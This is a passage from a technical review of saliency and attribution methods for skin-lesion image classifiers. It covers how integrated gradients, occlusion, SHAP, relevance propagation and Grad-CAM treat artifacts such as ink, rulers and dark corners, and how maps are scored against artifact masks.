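In the saturated example above, the path from 0 to 2 passes through the stretch where the output rises, so $x$ correctly gets a value of 1. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5%. They recommend checking the result against a property called completeness:

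$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

The pixel scores add up to the whole difference between the photograph and the baseline. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the total, so the scores may still be assigned to the wrong pixels.

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is the main difficulty for dark artifacts. With a black baseline, it is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however strongly the network responds to it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map. Ink, black ruler ticks and dark corners in skin photographs should have the same problem.

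Integrated gradients assigns the credit that the ink loses to other pixels. For example, a simple detector might subtract the brightness of an ink line from the brightness of the skin beside it. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), if the skin is 0.70 and the ink is 0.02, the detector outputs 0.68. It outputs 0 for a uniform baseline. Integrated gradients divides the 0.68 as follows.

| Baseline | Credit to skin | Credit to ink |
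|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | +0.70 | −0.02 |
| Medium gray (0.45) | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| White (1) | −0.30 | +0.98 |

All three rows describe the same detector, and each is correct by the method's own standard. With a black baseline, the map would show a bright band of skin around a line that appears irrelevant.

A similar effect may explain a published map from ophthalmology. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. In the resulting map, the insides of the retinal lesions had negative scores and the edges had positive scores. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. If the lesions were darker than the surrounding tissue, the black baseline alone could have produced much of this pattern.

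Setting the baseline to zero doesn't always make it black. Developers usually standardize images before feeding them to a network, often with averages from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs:

$$x_{\text{std}} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For the red channel, $\mu$ is 0.485 and $\sigma$ is 0.229, so a black pixel becomes about −2.1, and zero stands for a medium red value. Across all three channels, zero is a slightly warm gray. With a zero baseline after standardization, black ink therefore gets plenty of attribution and marks of that gray get almost none. Aksoy used ImageNet standardization and a zero baseline but does not say whether the zeros were set before or after standardization. The published integrated gradients scores could therefore come from maps that leave out black marks or from maps that leave out gray ones.

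Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that this is more than a technicality. They built two networks for recognizing handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took the same images shifted to run from −1 to 0. They adjusted the second network's constants to cancel the shift:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

Here $m$ is the shift, $w$ holds the first-layer weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the constants of the two networks. Both networks then gave the same output and the same plain gradient map for every image. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps, because zero was black in one network's inputs and white in the other's. The maps matched again when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. Researchers should therefore report the color of the baseline.

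Other baselines have different weaknesses. A blurred copy of the photograph works well for a thin tick, since blurring turns the tick into skin and so makes the copy differ greatly from the original there. But the inside of a wide patch or dark corner looks much the same after blurring, so its rim would get most of the credit. Random noise avoids favoring one color, though any single noisy image will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many such images reduces that problem but takes more computation.

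The images along the path are also unusual. In the network studied in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, most of the gradient accumulated near the start of the path, where the image was still almost black. If skin classifiers behave the same way, a map with a black baseline mostly reflects the network's response to images far darker than those it was trained on.

Repeated marks are a problem here too. If the score equals the strongest response among ten ticks, and each response grows in proportion to how far the picture has faded in, the same tick is strongest along the entire path and gets all the credit. The other nine get none, although any of them could have produced nearly the same score.

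Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1. Shapley values, an alternative from game theory, would give each input half. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its family that treats interchangeable inputs equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the family of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also don't specify the baseline, which determines the result for ink.

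### Occlusion and Kernel SHAP

Occlusion hides part of the photograph and measures what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. For a box at position $p$, the score is

$$O_c(p) = P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid x^{(p)})$$

where $x^{(p)}$ is the photograph with the box in place. A positive value means that hiding the area made class $c$ less probable. Of all these methods, occlusion is the closest to an intervention test, and it distinguishes reliance from mere detection. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on a car, but hiding the wheel affected the classification most.

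Occlusion works poorly when an image contains several copies of the same evidence. Suppose again that a network responds to the strongest of ten ruler ticks, and that the strongest response is 1.00 and the next is 0.98. Hiding the strongest tick lowers the response by only 0.02, and hiding any other tick changes nothing. A map made by hiding one tick at a time would be almost blank over the ruler, even though hiding all ten would remove the response entirely. The same could happen with four dark corners or a long ink line, if part of the artifact is enough to produce the response. A larger box helps only if it covers all the copies, and then it may also cover the lesion.

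Conversely, occlusion overcounts an effect that depends on two features together. If a ruler raises the melanoma score only when there is also a dark lesion, hiding either one removes the whole increase, so occlusion attributes the full increase to each. Occlusion scores therefore don't add up to the network's output, which makes a region's share of the total harder to interpret than with integrated gradients.

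The size of the box also limits the detail. A box 32 pixels wide, moving one pixel at a time, covers a 3-by-20-pixel tick completely at 390 positions and at least partly at 1,734. The tick's 60 pixels therefore become a blob many times larger on the map, much as they do with Grad-CAM. A smaller box gives a sharper map, but it may leave enough of the tick visible for the network to respond as before.

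Probabilities can also understate a patch's effect. In a classifier with two outputs, a benign score 6 points above the malignant score gives a benign probability of 99.8%. If hiding a patch reduces the lead to 4 points, the probability is still 98.2%. The patch supplied a third of the lead, but the map shows a change of less than two percentage points. Measuring the pre-softmax score avoids this.

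The gray box is unlike anything in the training images. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that when a test alters pixels, the output might drop only because the network has never seen such an image. For skin classifiers, there is the added problem that a uniform box with sharp edges looks a lot like a colored patch. If a classifier has learned to associate patches with benign lesions, a box over bare skin could lower the melanoma probability, and the map would then mark the bare skin as evidence of melanoma. This worry is realistic, since unfamiliar patches changed the diagnoses of Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier. Inpainting the hidden area instead of covering it with gray should reduce the effect.

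Kernel SHAP hides many combinations of regions instead of one region at a time. It estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding region $k$ over the possible sets $T$ of other visible regions:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{k\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ regions and $v(T)$ is the output when only the regions in $T$ are visible. In principle, this solves the problem of spare copies. If any one of ten equal ticks is enough for the full response, each gets a tenth of the credit, because each appears first in a tenth of all orderings. But each region belongs to $2^{d-1}$ sets, too many to try, so Kernel SHAP samples some of them and the maps vary from run to run. When Young and colleagues ran it twice on the same skin images and network, the maps had a mean structural similarity of 0.92 out of 1.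 To keep $d$ small, software usually groups pixels into segments, so a thin tick often shares a segment with the surrounding skin. Most of the combinations also look less like real photographs than an image with a single gray box does.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the network until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a conservation rule, under which the total relevance $R$ is the same in every layer:

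$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R^{(1)}$$

Many ways of sharing out the score satisfy this rule. The basic one follows the contributions that the network added up when it computed the score. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, it contributed $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. It gets back the same proportion of that neuron's relevance:

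$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extends this scheme to make separate maps for individual concepts inside the network.

Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. In a map for melanoma, ink that raises the score should be positive and a patch that lowers it should be negative. Plain gradient maps lose this information by taking absolute values, and Grad-CAM loses it by dropping negative totals.

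The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero and the relevances can become enormous. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to prevent this, with $z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The constant absorbs some relevance, so conservation is only approximate. The network's bias terms, constants that belong to no pixel, can absorb some too.

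The alpha-beta rule instead treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the form given by *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), it is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the positive and negative parts. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-weight rule, which drops negative contributions altogether.

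The rule can determine whether a colored patch appears in the map. Suppose a lesion contributes +5 to a melanoma neuron and the patch contributes −3, for a score of 2.

| Rule | Lesion | Patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +5.00 | −3.00 | 2.00 |
| Epsilon ($\varepsilon = 1$) | +3.33 | −2.00 | 1.33 |
| Alpha-beta ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) | +4.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Positive-weight ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | +2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

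Removing the patch would raise the score from 2 to 5, but the positive-weight rule leaves the patch out of the map. *ECQx* (2021) notes more generally that with $\beta = 0$, parts of a network that contributed only negatively may get no relevance. A researcher using this rule could start from the "benign" output instead, where the patch would probably count as positive evidence.

Dropping negative contributions can also cause false alarms. Suppose the lesion contributes +2, while the patch contributes +4 through one connection and −4 through another. The patch has no net effect, so the score is 2 with or without it. The basic rule correctly gives the patch zero relevance. The positive-weight rule counts only the +4 and gives the patch two thirds of the relevance. Even the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 1$ gives it one third. A network could easily have connections like these if it had learned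 to detect an artifact and discount it.

Researchers still have practical reasons to use these rules on images. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the alpha-beta rule and the related gamma rule, which favors positive contributions without dropping the rest, suited convolutional layers better than the epsilon rule. A common compromise is to apply epsilon to the fully connected layers and alpha-beta to the convolutional ones, as in *ECQx* and a study of tissue slides, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. Because the rules vary between papers and between layers, readers need more than the label "LRP" to interpret a paper's maps.

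The best rule may depend on the type of network. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) tested the rules on networks that process graphs instead of images, using artificial data with known signals. For structured signals, the epsilon and gamma rules put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes and did better than the other two rules. For very sparse signals, every rule put only about 17% to 23% on the correct nodes. The rules could therefore also do poorly on thin ruler ticks, but the networks were less accurate on the sparse data (about 80% against 100%), so they may not have fully learned the signal.

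Relevance propagation can also miss dark pixels. At the pixel layer, $a_i$ is the pixel's value, so the basic rule gives no relevance to a black pixel coded as zero. After ImageNet standardization, ink has a large negative value and can get relevance, while pixels near the average gray get little. Kindermans and colleagues found that relevance propagation, like integrated gradients with a zero baseline, gave different maps for their two matched networks. Software can avoid this by applying a special rule to the first layer.

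Sundararajan and colleagues object more broadly that relevance propagation can give different maps for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. Such networks would get identical results in any intervention test, so a difference between their maps can't reflect a difference in what they rely on.

The relevance each repeated mark receives depends on how the network combines its responses to the marks. If the network adds up its responses to ten tick marks, each mark receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If it keeps only the strongest response, implementations that send relevance back only to the largest input of each pooling step will highlight just one mark.

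### Predicted weak points

The table applies this arithmetic to the five artifacts. Its entries are predictions to be tested, and they assume that the classifier relies on the artifact.

| Artifact | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | Faint if the response is saturated | A blob much wider than the line; can't separate ink from pigment beneath it | Almost nothing with a black baseline; nearby skin lights up instead | Little change if the remaining ink is enough | Little relevance if black is coded as zero |
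| Ruler | Only the strongest tick, if the network ignores the rest | Overlap of about 0.06 for one tick; better for a full row | Strongest tick takes all the credit; black ticks get almost none | Almost blank if any one tick is enough | May mark one tick; possibly weak on sparse marks |
| Colored patch | Faint if the color is vivid; direction of effect lost | Missing from the melanoma map | Only the rim with a blurred baseline | Gray box may act as a patch itself | Missing from the melanoma map under the positive-weight rule |
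| Gel | Scattered specks on bubble rims | Bubbles merge with the lesion beneath them | Bright rims get little with a white baseline | Other bubbles make up for the hidden one; box also hides the lesion | Depends on whether the network adds up the bubbles |
| Dark corner | Mostly the inner edge | Good fit in size, but the border is vague | Almost nothing with a black baseline | Other corners make up for the hidden one | Little relevance if black is coded as zero |

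## How is the match between a map and an artifact scored?

To test these predictions, researchers lay each saliency map over an artifact mask and compute a score for how well the map marks the artifact. Several scoring methods are in common use, and they can rank the same maps in opposite orders.

### Four scores and what they miss

The relevance fraction is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the mask. If $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ and $G$ is the set of pixels in the mask, it is

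$$F = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced "relevance mass accuracy" in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) uses this measure to check attempts to correct ISIC 2019 classifiers that rely on artifacts.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap measure from the Grad-CAM examples above. It needs a yes-or-no map, so researchers rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, choose a threshold $\tau$ and keep the set $M_\tau$ of pixels above it:

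$$\text{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|M_\tau \cap G|}{|M_\tau \cup G|}$$

The area under the overlap curve combines the results from many thresholds. Aksoy's version is

$$\text{AUC-IoU} = \int_{0.05}^{0.95} \text{IoU}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The thresholds span a range of 0.9, so a perfect map scores 0.9 rather than 1. This score is unrelated to a classifier's AUC.

The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only the highest point of each map. That point counts as a hit if it lies inside the mask, and the score is the share of images with a hit.

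For an invented example, take a photograph of 10,000 pixels with an ink line that covers 500 of them, and three possible maps.

| Map | Relevance fraction | IoU at 0.5 | Area under overlap curve | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 50 equally bright pixels, all on the ink | 100% | 0.10 | 0.09 | Hit |
| Broad: 2,000 almost equal pixels that include all the ink, with the peak just beside it | 25% | 0.25 | 0.23 | Miss |
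| Stray peak: one ink pixel at 1.0 and 2,000 lesion pixels at 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.001 | Hit |

The sparse map has a higher relevance fraction than the broad map, but the broad map scores higher on both overlap measures. The map with the stray peak gets a full score in the pointing game, although nearly all of its relevance is on the lesion.

The relevance fraction ignores how relevance is spread within the mask, so a few extreme pixels can determine the score. This is why plain gradient maps scored best on a ResNet-50 in the tests in *Restricting the Flow* (2020). *Restricting the Flow* also used an alternative, which counts how many of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fall inside a box of $n$ pixels. Arras and her coauthors define the same measure for masks and call it relevance rank accuracy. It limits the influence of extreme values, but it ignores how much higher one pixel scores than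 another.

Negative values in a map are also a problem because the relevance fraction only makes sense if every pixel's value is zero or more. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning three color channels into one nonnegative value, and reported the best one for each saliency method. The choice could matter a great deal for colored patches. If a patch has negative values in a melanoma map, setting them to zero deletes the patch, while taking absolute values keeps it, so two papers can report different fractions for the same map.

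A map needs to fill the mask to score well on IoU, even if the classifier needs only part of the artifact. On large targets, vague maps can score higher than concentrated ones. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that produces less concentrated maps, on everyday photographs in which the objects filled 44% of the image on average. Their method put a median of 78% of its relevance inside the object's box, against 64% for Grad-CAM++, but its IoU was 0.26 against 0.43. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the image, their method had the highest IoU of all those tested.

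*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) also points out that a map can get a high IoU by covering one large target while missing several small ones. If one mask contained both a dark corner and a row of ruler ticks, the ticks would hardly affect the score. *Attention IoU* (2025) proposes a version that works on continuous values and so needs no threshold, but scoring each artifact separately is the simpler remedy here.

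A fixed guess can score well in the pointing game. In the 2016 study, always pointing at the center of the image scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs, slightly more than relevance propagation scored with one of the networks (68.1%). On a collection with smaller and more crowded objects, the center scored 27.7%. For artifacts, a good fixed guess would be near the edge. According to *CAMEO* (2026), for example, a ruler recurs in the upper-right corner of HAM10000 images, so always pointing there might score quite well.

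The 2016 study also widened every target by 15 pixels on each side, to be fair to coarse maps. This would expand a ruler tick of 3 by 20 pixels to 33 by 50, more than 27 times its area. Without such an allowance, whether a map's peak lands inside the target can depend on the position of the grid. Shahbodaghkhan's team argue from geometry that a target has to cover about four grid cells, two in each direction, for the peak to land inside it reliably. On a 7 by 7 grid, four cells make up 8% of the image, far more than a ruler tick covers. The team also tested brain scans in which pituitary tumors covered 1.4% of the image, or 0.9 of a cell. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumor in 1.3% of those scans, about as often as a random point would.

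### Correcting for area, and why that is not enough

A large artifact collects a lot of relevance even from a map that ignores it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the relevance fraction by the artifact's share of the image, a ratio they call lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{F}{|G|/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels in the image. A uniform map has a lift of 1.

Suppose that 18% of the relevance falls on an ink mark that covers 5% of the image. The ink then has 3.6 times its share of the relevance, which is a lift of 3.6. Now suppose that 45% falls on dark corners that cover 40% of another image. The relevance fraction is more than twice as high, but the lift is only 1.125, barely above chance. Lift cannot exceed one divided by the area share, which is 20 for the ink and 2.5 for the corners, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison between artifacts of very different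 sizes either. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) already corrected for area by comparing the mean relevance per pixel outside a box with the mean inside it.

Even a lift of 3.6 doesn't show that the classifier relies on the ink. Ink has sharp edges and strong colors, and a saliency method may highlight those in any network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. One group of networks trained on images where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. A second group trained on images where half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it didn't help tell them apart, and a third trained on images without it.

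The first group learned to use the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The second group's AUC stayed at about 0.89 whatever the test images contained. Yet the lift on watermarked test images was around 2 in all three groups, for integrated gradients, two rules of relevance propagation and two other methods. Whether the watermark was informative in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in lift between the first two groups. A simple edge filter, which uses no information from any network, also highlighted the watermark.

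Clark and colleagues did not use skin images or test Grad-CAM or occlusion, but the experiment shows why a score needs a control model. If ink has a lift of 3.6 in a classifier that relies on it and 3.4 in a control that doesn't, nearly all of the apparent success comes from the ink's appearance. If the control's lift is 1.1, the map does differ between the two classifiers.

The third group would have been a risky control, because networks can react to an artifact even when they could not have learned anything about it in training. Nauta's retrained classifier reacted to patches it had never seen, and the AUC of Clark's third group fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images where the watermark was associated with dogs. *ICON decomposition* (2026) takes this risk on ISIC 2019 by treating the true importance of an inserted microscope artifact as zero in the last two layers of a network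 trained without it. The second group is the better control, though an intervention test on single images would show more directly whether a network responds to the artifact.

The score a faithful map should get depends on how much the classifier relies on the artifact. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) shuffled the labels of images of similar species, then added a visible change to one class so that only the change predicted the label. A near-perfect classifier had to rely on the change, so the relevance fraction should have been close to 100% whatever the size of the change. None of the methods achieved this consistently. A skin classifier probably uses the lesion as well as the ink, so a faithful map should score below 100%. Nobody knows the right fraction in advance, which is another reason to compare classifiers whose reliance on the ink differs by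 a known amount.

### Aksoy's comparison on skin images

Aksoy's September 2025 comparison of seven methods is the most detailed scoring study on skin images. It used lesion masks, so it did not directly measure how well the maps localize artifacts. Of its 500 HAM10000 images, 167 showed melanomas. The classifier, a ResNet-18, had 92% accuracy but detected only 60% of the melanomas.

Four of the methods are forms of integrated gradients: the standard version, a version that averages over noisy copies of the image, and two (Blur IG and Guided IG) that integrate along a different path to the photograph. XRAI also builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image. LIME hides random combinations of segments and fits a simple linear model to the results. The seventh method is Grad-CAM. The last two columns of the table give the area under the overlap curve for the smallest and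 largest lesions.

| Method | Area under overlap curve | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.7 | Small lesions | Large lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.184 | 0.278 | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.254 |
| LIME | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.194 |
| Integrated gradients, noise-averaged | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.115 | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.171 |
| Blur IG | 0.098 | 0.143 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
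| Guided IG | 0.097 | 0.151 | 0.041 | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Integrated gradients, plain | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.087 |

The ranking depends heavily on the threshold. LIME comes fourth at 0.3 and first at 0.7, because its overlap stays the same while the others shrink. Someone who published results for only one threshold could recommend either XRAI or LIME, depending on which one they chose. Plain integrated gradients comes last at both thresholds.

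Aksoy describes the effect as a swing of more than 200 percentage points, which makes it sound larger than it is. For plain integrated gradients, the area under the curve is 33% lower than the IoU at a threshold of 0.3 and 203% higher than the IoU at 0.7, and the swing is the difference between those percentages. The IoU itself fell from 0.090 to 0.020 between the two thresholds. The area under the curve also has a maximum of 0.9, while the IoU can reach 1, which is why LIME's area under the curve is exactly 10% below its IoU at every threshold.

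Averaging over thresholds does not correct for area. A map that marked essentially the whole image would have an IoU equal to the lesion's area share at every threshold, so its final score would be 0.9 times that share. Aksoy's large lesions cover at least 14.4% of the image, so this useless map would score at least 0.130 on them, more than plain integrated gradients, Blur IG or Guided IG did. On a lesion that covers 30% of the image, it would score 0.27, more than XRAI's average for large lesions. This kind of scoring penalizes sparse maps most, because they can put all their relevance on the lesion and still leave most of it unmarked.

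Some or all of Grad-CAM's fall to 0.046 on small lesions may come from how the score is calculated rather than from the method. Small lesions cover at most 6.9% of the image, so a map that marks the whole image would also score less than half as much on any small lesion as on any large one. Blur IG scored 0.096 on both groups, which is below the whole-image map's score on large lesions but above the 0.062 that such a map could reach on small ones. Relative to that map, Blur IG did better on small lesions.

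The study gives good reason to expect a low IoU from Grad-CAM on small artifacts, but it does not show that Grad-CAM would miss them. A ruler or a line of ink is much thinner than any of these lesions, has more contrast and usually lies nearer the edge, and any of these differences could raise or lower its share of the relevance. The Grad-CAM maps also came from a layer that Aksoy had frozen after its training on everyday photographs, so its features were never adapted to skin. Measuring lift on artifact masks, with a control model, would be a much better test.

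### The ISIC 2019 artifact masks

Until recently, most artifact labels for ISIC 2019 recorded whether an artifact was present but not where it was. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, for instance, uses separate classifiers to infer which of seven artifacts each image contains. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues ran three networks that outline hair, but used the outlines only to label an image as hairy if hair covered more than 3% of it. None of the scores above can be computed from such labels.

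The masks that Wegley and colleagues released in November 2026 can be used to score the match between a saliency map and an artifact. They mark dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 images (about 36%), rulers in 3,445 (about 14%) and ink in 621 (about 2.5%).

Annotators traced the ink by hand with a brush tool in ordinary image editors. For dark corners, they fitted a black circle to the clear part of the picture and marked everything outside it. For rulers, the network ChimeraNet produced a first draft of the mask, which annotators corrected where they thought it necessary. ChimeraNet had an accuracy of 98% on HAM10000 but an IoU of only 0.65. The IoU is more informative because most pixels are plain skin, so even a poor mask can have high accuracy. A saliency map that matched a ruler perfectly could score an IoU of only about 0.65 against an uncorrected mask of that quality.

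The team met regularly to agree on what counted as ink and where a shadow ended, and redrew masks that were too tight or too loose. In a final audit, three reviewers checked the ink masks and two checked the dark corners. The team doesn't mention rulers in describing that audit and gives no figure for how well annotators agreed.

Rulers also share a mask file with hair. A relevance fraction computed from that file would count relevance on hair as relevance on the ruler unless researchers separated the two first. Dark corners pose the opposite problem because they can be very large. If the clear area is a circle that just fits inside a square image, the corners cover 21% of the image, so lift can't exceed 4.7. There are no masks for colored patches, although some of the strongest evidence of classifiers relying on an artifact is for these patches, and Rieger's team had already made patch masks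 for an earlier set of ISIC images.

Nobody seems to have scored saliency maps with the new masks yet. Doing so would also require a classifier proven to rely on ink or rulers and a control that has passed the same intervention test.

### Scores that need no mask

When masks are missing, researchers often score a map by changing the image and watching the classifier's output. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (May 2026) tested several of these scores on images where they knew what a map should highlight. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were unrelated to the shapes, and the four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the networks must have been using the shapes. The team made maps with ten methods, measured how closely each map matched the true shape,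 and checked which scores rose and fell with that match.

Average Drop, a widely used score, did worst. It keeps only the highlighted parts of the image and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. A map that highlights everything removes nothing, so it gets a perfect score. The composite score ADCC adds a penalty for highlighting too much, but the team still got a good score with a map that was 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels.

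ROAD held up better. It compares the effect of removing the most relevant pixels with that of removing the least relevant ones, filling the gaps with a blend of their surroundings. Because it uses only the order of the pixels, it gives the same result for a sharp map and a washed-out one with the same ranking. The team therefore combined it with two other measures into a new score:

$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

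Coherency is high if the map stays similar when the method runs again on only the highlighted parts of the image, and complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. A low value on any one component lowers the whole score. ARCC followed the true match most closely on the shapes and roughly tied with ROAD on a second synthetic set, which contains artificial birds.

The known answers are only approximate, because a network might recognize a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map of that corner would then match the full shape poorly. Domeniconi and colleagues also included many very small shapes, which suits ARCC because it penalizes broad maps. For a classifier that relies on dark corners, a broad map could be correct but would still get a lower ARCC score.

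## Do Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion maps highlight ink and rulers?

No study of skin classifiers reports how often Grad-CAM highlights ink or rulers that the classifier has been shown to use. *Global Saliency* (Pfau et al., 2019) comes closest, measuring the saliency map's values on ink across a whole set of clinical photographs. No known study, even from 2025 or 2026, makes such a measurement on ink or rulers for integrated gradients or occlusion. Most of the other evidence consists of example pictures, which can show that a map highlighted ink in one photograph but are poor evidence of how often this happens, because researchers choose which pictures to print.

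### Heat on ink across a whole dataset

Pfau's team trained three DenseNet-121 networks on photographs in which ink was related to the diagnosis in different ways. The baseline network learned from the original collection, minus a tenth held out for validation, in which ink was more common with some diagnoses than with others. For the balanced network (the paper calls it "unbiased"), the team combined all the inked photographs of each diagnosis with half as many uninked ones. Ink then appeared in about two thirds of the photographs of every diagnosis, so it could not help the network predict the right one. The third network learned only from inked photographs. All three had similar average AUCs, between 0.746 and 0.757.

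The team located the ink with another network, trained on 300 masks made with simple color rules. They judged its masks as good as a person's in 95% of images, but had no hand-drawn masks to check this against.

The two kinds of maps were Grad-CAM and competitive gradient-times-input. The second method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. It keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if that score is higher than the pixel's score for every other class, and a negative score only if it is lower. Without that comparison, the method would give the same map as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, provided the gradient stayed constant along the path. Its results are the nearest thing to a measured test of integrated gradients on ink.

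The team summarized each map in two ways. One summary is the average heat per ink pixel,

$$m = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G} R_p$$

where $G$ is the ink mask and $R_p$ is the heat at pixel $p$. The other is the share of the hottest 2% of pixels, $T$, that lie on ink:

$$n = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}$$

Like the relevance fraction, the second summary tends to be higher when the ink covers more of the photograph.

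Neither summary is a detection rate, and comparing the amount of heat between networks is risky. The balanced and ink-only networks had very similar confidence in their predictions (P = 0.67), but the values in their competitive maps differed clearly (P < 0.0001). The team therefore rescaled the average heat separately for each network. The results are much more useful for comparing heat on ink between diagnoses within one network than for comparing it between networks.

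In the baseline network, the maps showed more heat on ink for photographs of melanoma than for those of most other diagnoses. The same may be true of nevi and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths that are often brown. Ink heat also varied more between diagnoses in the baseline network than in the other two networks, roughly as expected from faithful maps if the baseline network had learned a link between ink and diagnosis.

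Oddly, the heat on ink appeared for melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses, the three classes with the least ink in the training data. A network that had learned only how often ink goes with each diagnosis should treat it as evidence for actinic keratosis or basal cell carcinoma. Pfau's team suggest that ink looks like skin pigment, which would fit, since all three lesions are often dark. They reached this explanation by ruling out others and say that it needs confirmation. Errors in the ink masks could also explain the result, because color rules could easily label the blue-gray pigment of some melanomas as ink, and heat on the lesion would then count as heat on ink.

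Both explanations should apply equally to the balanced network, yet the diagnoses differed less there. The variance between classes fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but this drop was not significant (P = 0.33) and may be due to chance. The test presumably compared seven class averages with seven others, so only a very large change would have been significant.

### Does heat on ink predict wrong diagnoses?

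The team also checked whether the network made more mistakes on photographs with more heat on ink. They sorted the validation images by the amount of heat on ink, measured accuracy on the tenth with the least, and then measured it again as they added images with progressively more. For this analysis, they trained the network on a collection expanded by about 8,000 photographs.

Accuracy fell as Pfau's team added hotter images of most diagnoses (Kendall's tau -0.889), but rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (tau 0.806). Tau runs from -1, where accuracy falls at every step, to 1, where it rises at every step. The team conclude that the network treated ink as a sign of melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, which would raise its accuracy on lesions with either diagnosis and lower it on others.

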